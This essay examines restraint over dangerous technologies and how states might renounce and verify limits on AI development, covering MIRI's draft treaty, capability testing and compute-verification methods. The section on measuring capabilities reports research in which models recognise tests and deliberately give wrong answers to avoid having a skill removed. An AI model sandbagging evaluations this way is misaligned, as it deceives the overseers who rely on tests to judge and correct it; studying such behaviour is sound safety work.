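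Mirror life is the most recent of the three cases, and the only one in which scientists acted before anyone had the capability. Living things use molecules of a particular handedness, and a mirror organism would be built from the mirror images of those molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread without natural controls. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the work. Some of the signatories, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

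Researchers discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Researchers agree much more about banning the organism than about restricting the research that leads to it. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, and some chemists fear that a broad ban would end harmless work. As of 2026, nobody is known to have made a mirror cell, which the 2024 paper estimated was at least a decade away. No treaty mentions mirror life by name. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid making a mirror cell as a weapon, but not out of curiosity.

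The promise not to create mirror life has been easy to keep so far. Scientists would gain little from a whole mirror bacterium, since chemists can make the useful molecules without one, and the few groups with the necessary skills mostly agree with the warning. The promise will really be tested if the work becomes cheap enough for a single laboratory, as genome editing did. In the insulin case and in He's, colleagues knew about the breach long before the public did. Scientists can often detect a breach by someone in their own community, but nobody is obliged to report it.

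### What surveys of abandoned technologies can show

Researchers have also looked for restraint in fields other than biology and nuclear physics. Maas's survey in Verfassungsblog includes radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller with about 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas argues that such cases are more common than people think. A technology that nobody built leaves few records, and people later assume it would never have worked.

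Maas's list is good evidence that governments and firms sometimes drop technologies that their rivals might want. It cannot show how often they do so, because Maas looked for technologies that had been abandoned or delayed and did not count comparable ones that went ahead. Some of the cases are also weaker than they seem. Maas credits treaties with ending Vietnam-era weather control programmes, but the United States stopped its rainmaking over Vietnam in 1972, after journalists exposed it, and the treaty against such methods opened for signature only in 1977. He also includes an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but the air force launched them in 1963 before dropping the idea, which is a different kind of restraint from never starting.

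In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts studies fewer cases and examines how much the actors gave up. His cases are geoengineering, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. Geoengineering might bring benefits of 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by limiting global warming, for a thousandth of that amount, yet activists and climate scientists have prevented most research on it. Challenge trials might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier.

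In these cases social norms were strongest when regulators enforced them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the rules would be fined, and doctors would also stop working with it. Regulators have reason to be cautious, since the public blames them for approving something harmful but seldom for holding back something useful. Blocking a technology's use also slows its improvement. Engineers who build few reactors don't learn to build them cheaply, so the case for reactors stays weak.

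A norm that depends on a small group of scientists can also collapse quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within about two years. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo could work in the same way for AI, because so many people have already built careers in it.

AI Impacts chose its cases because people had held back, so it has the same selection problem as Maas. It is more worried that the people who held back may never have been much tempted. Geoengineering would benefit the whole world, but no company could charge for a cooler planet. A vaccine maker that finished two months early would have saved many lives without necessarily selling more doses. By this reasoning, the cases show that norms can stop work valuable to society, but are weaker evidence that norms can stop work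 that would make one firm or government rich or powerful.

A fairer test would list technologies that seemed tempting at the time and count how many were pursued, but it would still miss secret violations. A researcher making that list in 1978 would probably have recorded biological weapons as given up by both superpowers. AI Impacts itself names the Soviet biological weapons programme as the best example of a government secretly doing what a norm forbids. The record of restraint is least reliable for the technologies that are hardest to inspect, because breaches are easiest to hide there.

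## What exactly would a state renounce in AI?

When West Germany promised in 1954 not to manufacture atomic weapons, the meaning was clear. A state that wanted to renounce something in AI would first have to decide what to renounce, because a dangerous AI capability isn't a separate object like a bomb. A model that can help a bank find security flaws in its software can also help a thief find them, and the developer may not know the model has this ability until someone tests it.

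A state could renounce five main kinds of things in AI. It could limit an input, such as training compute. It could forbid an activity, such as using AI systems to automate AI research, or a measured capability, such as helping to make biological weapons or attacking computer networks without human guidance. It could rule out an end state, usually superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. Or it could forbid a use, such as letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

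Nuclear weapons do fairly well on four tests that matter for any promise to renounce a capability. Governments can define a bomb in advance, outsiders can look for signs of one by counting uranium and plutonium, nobody builds one by accident, and a country can give up the bomb but keep its nuclear power stations. Biological weapons are much harder to detect and to separate from vaccine work, and the Soviet Union took advantage of both difficulties.

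### Telling military from civilian uses

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have agreed to limit some weapons and repeatedly failed to agree on limits for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe trace much of the difference to two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether both versions are developed in the same way, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

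Inspectors have to look more closely to detect a breach when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also widespread, looking more closely reveals secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. An inspector who checks that a factory isn't arming its drones also learns how the country makes its other drones. The table shows how the two properties combine, using Vaynman and Volpe's examples.

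| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships: agreements with little or no inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

The argument was tested on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size of battleships without any inspectors, because foreign intelligence services could recognise heavy armour and large guns. Nuclear plants are harder to judge, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But inspectors at a reactor learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so states could let them in. Even West German officials, who worried that their reactor firms would be spied on, raised no concern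 about wider military secrets.

Satellites also fit the theory, as a case where control was difficult. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought they would reveal too much. Satellites did only a few specialised jobs at the start of the space age, and the problem became severe in the 1970s, once they had many uses. A technology can therefore become harder to control as it spreads to more uses.

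Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI to anyone who can't examine its inner workings, and states will use it in so many systems that they won't want to show those workings to a rival. They advise governments to regulate observable behaviour, though they accept that states could then respond only after the damage was done. Their theory deliberately leaves out politics and the balance of power, so it predicts how hard an agreement would be, all else being equal.

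The prediction is most convincing for a ban on military AI. It is weaker for a limit on all large training runs, because inspectors wouldn't need to tell military models from civilian ones. But the state would also have to give up the civilian models those runs would produce, and inspectors in a data centre might still see trade secrets.

Some parts of AI are also easier to observe than others. In *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper written at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) applies the same theory separately to a model's inputs, its capabilities, the products built on it and the way people deploy them. He finds ambiguity at every stage. For example, computing power assigned to climate modelling could equally run simulations for military planning. But he considers computing power a more promising input than data or algorithms for telling civilian from military work.

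### Five objects and four tests

The ratings below are rough judgements, and better monitoring could change some of them.

| Object of the ban | Definable in advance? | Visible from outside? | Easy to cross by accident? | Separable from civilian use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a limit | Yes, as a number | Partly, through chips and data centres | No | No |
| AI automating AI research | Only loosely | Barely | Yes, by degrees | Barely |
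| A measured capability | Only through a test | Only with access to the model | Yes | Usually not |
| Superintelligence | Not in a testable way | Not reliably before it exists | Possibly | Yes, but the route to it is not |
| AI deciding on nuclear launch | Mostly | No | Yes, through habit | Yes |

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would cost the civilian economy nothing, which is probably one reason the United States and China were able to agree in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision. But an AI system could still shape much of that decision when a human gives the order, because a commander with ten minutes to decide may see only what the system has selected from the radar data. Foreign governments can't inspect command software to find out whether this is happening. Watching behaviour doesn't help either, because the first visible breach could be a nuclear attack.

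Automated AI research has no such clear line. Programmers at AI companies already use models to write code, so a ban would have to set a limit on how much models may help. A company could cross that limit over several months without anyone deciding to. Inspectors would struggle too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one isn't doing forbidden research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival.

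Campaigners name superintelligence more often than any other target for a ban. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it, as Scher and colleagues report in the 2026 conference version of their paper. Nobody sells a superintelligence, so a state that renounced it would give up no existing product. As with mirror bacteria, states would probably find it easier to agree to ban the end product than the research that leads to it.

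MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that, the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its other limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The treaty's purpose is to prevent superintelligence, but a state would renounce a list of earlier steps that others can check.

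### The limits in MIRI's draft

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and certain research, possibly for decades. The main limits would be on FLOP, the arithmetic operations used in training.

| What the draft covers | Limit | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Slightly below the near-leading models of August 2025, as a margin for better methods |
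| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10²³ FLOP | Nobody can recall published models, but states can stop large changes to them |
| Training that needs approval and monitoring | Above 10²² FLOP | Models of this size have seemed harmless, and hobbyists would not reach it by accident |
| Chips outside monitored sites | At most 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, about $500,000 in 2025 | Few individuals own this many, and a banned training run on them would take too long |

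These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk only above 10²⁵ FLOP, and even then imposes extra duties rather than a ban. Scher and colleagues answer that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The naval treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships.

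They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. A regulator can count compute, so it stands in for ability, as sales do for effort in Schelling's example. Under the draft, a developer must use either the total number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that a company can't make a training run look smaller by its choice of number format.

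The chip limit and the training limits are only partly consistent. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, running at half their maximum speed in an 8-bit format, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, someone with a permitted, unmonitored cluster could reach the 10²³ FLOP limit for altering an older model in about 73 days. Scher and colleagues accept that the coalition might have to lower the chip limit, perhaps to eight.

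A bigger difficulty is that compute has no fixed relation to danger. The International Atomic Energy Agency can keep using 8 kg of plutonium as its standard because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. In AI, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year, according to an estimate cited in the draft. If that continued, a training run of 10²² FLOP a little over four years from now would produce as good a model as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does today.

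For this reason the draft also bans research. It restricts four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- methods for training across scattered chips or otherwise evading the limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient chips

Officials would classify each project in these areas as banned or allowed under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities.

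The research ban is meant to prevent sudden jumps in progress as well as steady improvement. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find a very different approach that needs few chips, and counting chips would then reveal little.

The research ban does badly on all four tests. It is hard to define which discoveries would "materially advance" superintelligence. A few people with ordinary computers could do some of the work unseen. A scientist might make a forbidden discovery by accident, and the draft asks states to set up secure channels for reporting such cases. Much of the work is also ordinary computer science. MIRI's precise limit on training therefore depends on a much vaguer ban to remain meaningful. The field's small size helps.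 MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them essential.

The treaty's two leaders, the United States and China, would have more control than other states over what those states had renounced. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a training limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. The two countries could also amend the treaty by themselves, unless they admitted others to its governing council. Any party could leave with twelve months' notice (the NPT requires three), but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

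Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement has no political support yet and would sacrifice useful technology. They allow exceptions for activities such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing, which could exceed the main limit under supervision. A state that doubts superintelligence is near or would be deadly has little reason to accept limits this strict.

### Why capabilities are hard to measure

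Banning a measured capability seems fairer than banning compute, because it targets what people fear. A model would be illegal if it could help someone build a weapon, whatever its size. But such a ban can only work as well as the tests used to measure that capability.

Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Hickey gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which could find its way around a map and draw a picture using the typesetting language LaTeX, though nobody had trained it for either task. Those abilities are harmless, but harmful ones may appear in the same way. Users can also find new ways to get more out of an old model, such as better instructions or added tools. If a model fails a test today, the testers have shown only that they couldn't bring out the ability, and the model may still have it.

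Tests also saturate, meaning the best models all score close to the maximum. In 2020 the best model answered fewer than half the questions correctly on a widely used exam covering 57 subjects. By 2024 several scored around 90 per cent, and the exam could no longer distinguish between them. A treaty that defined a forbidden ability by such a test would soon cover nearly every new model, including many harmless ones. Harder tests postpone the problem, but someone has to keep writing them and every party has to accept each replacement. A perfect score on written questions about viruses also doesn't show that a model could guide a beginner through the laboratory work.

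Unlike plutonium under inspection, models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though less well than people. In a December 2024 experiment, the British group Apollo Research let models read a document stating that a high score in arithmetic would lead their developers to remove the skill. Some models then deliberately gave wrong answers. The researchers had designed the experiment to provoke this, so it shows that models can hide an ability, but not that they often do.

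OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra illustrates these problems. OpenAI sorts models by level of risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more tests, OpenAI decided that Astra was its first model to reach that level, and announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

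At the Critical level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The definition is clear enough for a company to act on, but two governments could argue for years over how many systems count as "many" and which count as "well-protected". Defenders want much the same ability, because they need to find the flaws before attackers do.

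A developer may not know that a model has a banned capability until after building it. Astra already existed when OpenAI began to suspect that it had crossed the line, and the company needed another 25 days to decide that it had. If the United States had promised that nobody on its territory would create such a model, OpenAI would have broken that promise before anyone knew. A ban on a capability therefore needs a second rule about what happens after an accidental breach, such as locking the model away or destroying it. Under OpenAI's framework, reaching the Critical level leads to stronger safeguards instead. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model. The company released it two days after the designation, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

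OpenAI had written the definition, run the tests and judged the result, so a foreign government would want someone else to check. This doesn't show that OpenAI judged wrongly, and it had little commercial reason to report a dangerous ability in its own product. The government would also have to keep track of changes to the tests. According to the model's system card, which describes OpenAI's safety testing, the company had by 22 September updated some of its tests of whether Astra behaves as intended and added results from the new versions (OpenAI, 2026).

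Capability tests are still useful in a supporting role. In MIRI's draft, officials would test models trained below the main limit and lower the limit if these models were more capable than expected. A wrong result would then leave the limit in the wrong place for a while, but would not by itself determine whether a state had broken its commitment.

### Binding the firms

When Japan and West Germany renounced nuclear weapons, they mostly had to restrain their own governments. Private companies build most frontier models, so a state that renounced something in AI would have to bind those companies by law. A promise about AI's role in nuclear launch is the exception, because a government can give orders to its own armed forces.

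The most direct tool is prohibition. A law like Germany's War Weapons Control Act could make it a crime to exceed a compute limit. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States has often restricted private industry to fulfil a treaty. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms, and after the country joined the Montreal Protocol, it amended the Clean Air Act to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Prohibition works best where the line is clear, because a company must know beforehand whether it is about to commit a crime. A numerical limit therefore suits prohibition better than a ban on a capability that shows up only after training.

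Licensing suits cases where the danger depends on details. A company must apply for permission first, and a regulator can refuse or set conditions. MIRI's draft would require this, under the name "approval", for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing before the run began. Regulators already work inside private plants in other industries, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

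How well licensing works depends on how well the regulator understands the risk. Scher and colleagues argue that licensing is not enough on its own because nobody, including regulators, yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. This objection is much weaker for ordinary dangers such as cyberattacks, where a regulator could require tests and security measures that experts already understand.

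Liability leaves the decision to the company but makes it pay for harm. This encourages caution even about dangers that no official has thought of, and insurers may also demand precautions. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the prospect of larger damages adds no further deterrent, even when the possible harm is catastrophic. It may also be hard to prove in court that a particular model made an attack possible. Above all, a state that relies on liability alone renounces nothing, because a company that expects enough profit may take the risk. Liability can support a ban or a licence, for instance by making anyone who evades the rules pay for all resulting damage, but it can't replace either.

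Each of these tools would face challenges in court. If the US government seized chips, the Constitution would require it to compensate their owners. A ban on publishing research would raise free speech questions that the Supreme Court has never resolved for nuclear secrets. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the appeals court ruled.

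Companies can also spread their work across borders, for example by employing an engineer in a second country who operates chips in a third. Scher and colleagues deal with this by making each state responsible for any part of banned research that happens on its territory, including funding, teaching and hosting chips.

The form of the rule also affects how long it lasts. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. If Congress had passed the same rule as a law, he would have needed its votes to repeal it.

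## How could restraint in large-scale AI development be verified?

While President Biden's reporting rule lasted, American officials and courts could deal with a company that hid a training run, but a foreign government has no such power. If the United States and China each promised to limit AI training, both would want their own evidence that the other was complying. An internationally accepted way to check developers' claims could also lower geopolitical tension, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

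### Why inspectors would start with chips

Specialised chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to uranium and plutonium. Developers also need electricity, data and algorithms, but electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that an inspector could never be sure of having found every copy.

Chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the world's advanced ones. Large clusters of chips are also easy to spot because they use so much power. An Nvidia H100 can draw 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, about as much as 58,000 American homes, before counting cooling and the rest of the servers. Satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling equipment such a site needs.

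Satellites are less useful against a government that is trying to hide its chips, because it could put them underground or in a disguised building. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a banned training run might not need a large building. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI, 2024). Inspectors would still have to find the chips already sold.

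Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what they are doing.

### Four things to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divide the task into four parts. Inspectors would have to establish that:

- the state used its declared chips for the jobs it declared
- those jobs complied with the rules
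- the declared chips did no other large jobs
- the state has no other large collection of chips

A cheating state has to get past only one of these checks, so it will choose the weakest. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching each of the first three kinds of breach but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden collection of chips, the detection chance p in the earlier inequality would be 20 per cent.

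Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, three that use technology and three that rely on people. Each complete layer could cover all four parts by itself, with the others as backup. The layers are meant for large-scale work, which they define as thousands of chips running for several months.

Detection at that scale would not be enough to enforce the treaty MIRI has drafted, which would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed MIRI assumes, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in about 12 days. Two thousand running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit. A state could therefore break the treaty with a training run that RAND's methods might miss even if they worked as intended.

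### Checks built into the chip

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then keep a record of every job. The chip would sign each record with a secret key to certify that it had trained a particular model with particular code and data. Confidential Computing lets two parties enter secret data into a program that both have read and that outputs only an agreed result. A government could use this to test a foreign model without seeing the model's parameters.

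This layer shows most clearly what a chip has done, and parts of it exist. Companies including Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

Securing the chips is difficult because the state under inspection possesses them and may also control the company that designed them. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in related security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors would also need to know that the factory had built each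 chip as designed, but according to *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, no single technique protects well enough against tampering at the factory.

A chip could also block forbidden jobs, or slow down unless it regularly received a new permit. Without new permits, hidden chips would soon be useless, which would solve the problem of secret data centres. But whoever issued the permits could shut down a rival's AI industry by withholding them. One safeguard would be to require several parties to approve any shutdown.

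### Devices attached to the chips

The second and third layers use devices that observe the chips from outside. Inspectors could add these devices to existing data centres, and both sides could examine a simple device far more thoroughly than a modern AI chip.

Network taps, the second layer, copy data as it passes along a cable. Chips training one model together have to exchange results constantly, so their traffic should match the job their owner declared. To capture all this traffic, though, engineers would have to redesign networking hardware that is proprietary or packaged with the chips. A tap also reveals little about encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key.

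Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that network taps are most practical on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, because those cables carry much less data than the ones inside. The upfront cost would be less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Inside the building, inspectors would probably have to introduce taps in phases.

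The third layer combines physical measurements with repeated calculations. Inspectors rerun random pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides have secured, and check whether the results roughly match. This tests whether the work happened as declared. Sensors that record the chips' power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals help to show whether the chips did anything else, because a hidden job would make the declared ones look too slow or the power use too high.

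This is a form of material accounting, and measurement errors limit it just as they do at a plutonium plant. Suppose inspectors can account for a year's work by 10,000 H100s to within 5 per cent. The uncertain part equals the work of 500 chips running all year, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To rule out a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.3 per cent of the work.

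Baker and colleagues think that such precision might require one sensor per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Engineers still have to find or build suitable sensors and work out how much power a given job should use. They also need better tests for false records, because a state might be able to invent results that pass the check when the calculation is repeated.

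A secure processor attached to an AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test such a device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. An enclosure around the processor and the AI chip would destroy the AI chip if it detected tampering.

### From a declaration to a finding

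An imagined inspection shows how some of these methods could work together. It roughly follows the working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* and the method Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

A state declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and says it uses them only to run approved models for customers. Inspectors visit the site, count the chips, compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records, and install cameras that would show anyone removing a chip. They also tap every cable that carries data in or out.

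From then on, the taps compute a hash of all the data that passes through them. A hash is a short code calculated from data. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a different hash, and in practice nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data, which includes customers' messages and company secrets, and a log of what the chips were doing at each moment.

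A month later, the inspectors choose an hour at random. According to the log, the chips spent that hour answering 40,000 questions with an approved model. The operator must copy the stored data for that hour to computers in a sealed room with no outside connection. Neither side trusts the other's machines, so several different computers run the same checks and compare results. They first recalculate the hashes, which shows whether the operator has altered the data since the taps recorded it. Then they run the same questions through the approved model and compare its answers with the stored ones. The inspectors learn only whether the results are consistent with the log.

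If the results are consistent, the approved model probably produced that hour's answers. But some of the chips could have been doing other work that sent nothing along the cables, so inspectors also need to know how much computing the declared work required and whether any capacity was left over.

An inconsistent result would be harder to interpret. The operator might have used a forbidden model, but a cosmic ray might also have changed a bit in a computer's memory, or the software might have misjudged an unusual case. The working draft proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more information, to determine whether the cause was an error or cheating. It leaves open what those steps would be.

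The draft also sets targets for any such system. Installation should take weeks or months, and the equipment should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet met these targets at a full-sized data centre.

### How many checks are enough?

Inspectors can detect misuse without checking every chip. Suppose a state misuses 1 per cent of its chips and checking a misused chip always reveals the misuse. A single random check then has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. The chance that 300 independent checks all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misused chip.

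| Share of chips misused | Chance that checking a misused chip reveals it | Chance that 300 checks find a case | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3% | about 30,000 |

The total number of chips hardly affects these figures, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000. But 1 per cent of a million is 10,000 chips. A state that misused only 1,000 of its million chips could still exceed MIRI's training limit in 12 days, and 300 perfect checks would catch it only about a quarter of the time.

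Real checks also produce false alarms. Suppose one check in 1,000 finds a mismatch on a chip that nobody has misused. In a round of 300 checks, an honest state would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. With a round every month, it would almost certainly have one within a year. If one state in 20 were cheating by misusing 1 per cent of its chips, and a check always exposed a misused chip, only about one in six rounds that raised an alarm would involve a cheating state. Inspectors who treated every alarm as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but if they dismissed alarms as faults, a cheating state could blame faults for its violations.

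The sampling calculation also assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently of the others. A state that has learned to forge one record can probably forge them all, so 300 checks may be no better than one. Inspectors also can't sample chips they don't know about.

Using several unrelated verification methods helps more than repeating one. If two methods each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a breach, together they would have a 75 per cent chance, and six such methods would have a 98 per cent chance. These figures hold only if the methods fail for different reasons, which is a good reason to add human sources to the technical ones.

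### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The fourth layer is a whistleblower programme that would give people who work on leading AI models a safe way to report a breach. Many people work on each model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Employees could confidentially see some of their employer's declarations, so that they could recognise a false one. They would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for the employer to silence them. The programme could offer anonymity and financial rewards.

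If each of 300 employees had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a breach, the chance of at least one report would be about 95 per cent. With only 20 employees, it would be 18 per cent. But employees who share a loyalty, or fear the same police, don't decide independently. Despite its size, the Soviet biological weapons programme ran for some fifteen years before a defector proved that it existed.

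In the fifth layer, inspectors interview staff about an agreed set of topics and look for inconsistencies. These interviews could expose a breach that nobody intended to report, but their value depends on how well staff can lie. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies provide the sixth layer. They can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computer networks without the other state's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from these agencies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also separates methods that a state can use alone from those that require access or an agreement about hardware. Intelligence is harder for other countries to assess, though, because publishing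 the evidence may expose its source. States with weak agencies might have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

Governments could set up all three human layers fairly quickly, since they already use similar methods elsewhere. These layers also protect the technical ones, because secretly altering a chip's design would normally require approval from several people at the manufacturer, any of whom might reveal it. But as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer employees will know what a company is doing, though people would probably still run the organisation and maintain its data centres.

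### Where MIRI and RAND differ

Scher and Thiergart study how inspectors could do three narrower tasks: locate chips, show that known chips aren't running a large training job, and confirm that a safety test used the right model. They agree with the RAND team that most of the technology needs years of research. Their main contribution is to show how much inspectors could do without it. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

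They also propose limiting the connections between chips. During training, chips exchange large sets of corrections to the model's parameters, whereas an answer to a customer is a short stream of text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but slow their connection to everything else. The group could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but wouldn't have to see any code. But at the speed MIRI assumed in its later draft treaty, 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in about three months, so enforcing that treaty would require smaller groups or additional checks.

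Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. The Soviet case supports the more cautious view, at least for a state that can frighten its scientists. Scher and Thiergart also think verification is likely to be feasible soon for many agreements, given substantial political will. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the technical layers until researchers make much more progress.

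Much of this disagreement arises because the teams want to verify different things. RAND's aim is closer to showing what every model in a data centre has done, which is harder than showing that the data centre can't train a large model. Scher and Thiergart also assume that governments want an agreement enough to open their data centres to foreigners. The two teams' agreement on other points is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently, because Scher and Thiergart drew on Baker's then-unpublished work for their account of how to track chip use.

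### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, their deal bans runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

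The summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) says that, under the plan, the two countries track 98.5 per cent of chips through audited "whitesites" and monitor data centres. The technology takes one to two years to develop. The plan assumes the countries have about ten years before anyone could assemble enough computing power outside the system to matter. It also tries to slow research into better algorithms. If progress comes mainly from adding chips, inspectors who count chips will have a better idea of what each country can build.

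Tracking 98.5 per cent of chips would leave 15,000 of every million untracked. If those were H100s and ran together for three months, they could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the amount that developers had to report under Biden's order. One government would have to gather all of them, and by the 2030s such a run might produce a model well behind the best legal ones. But if the world's stock of chips grew tenfold and the tracked share stayed the same, the number of untracked chips would also grow tenfold.

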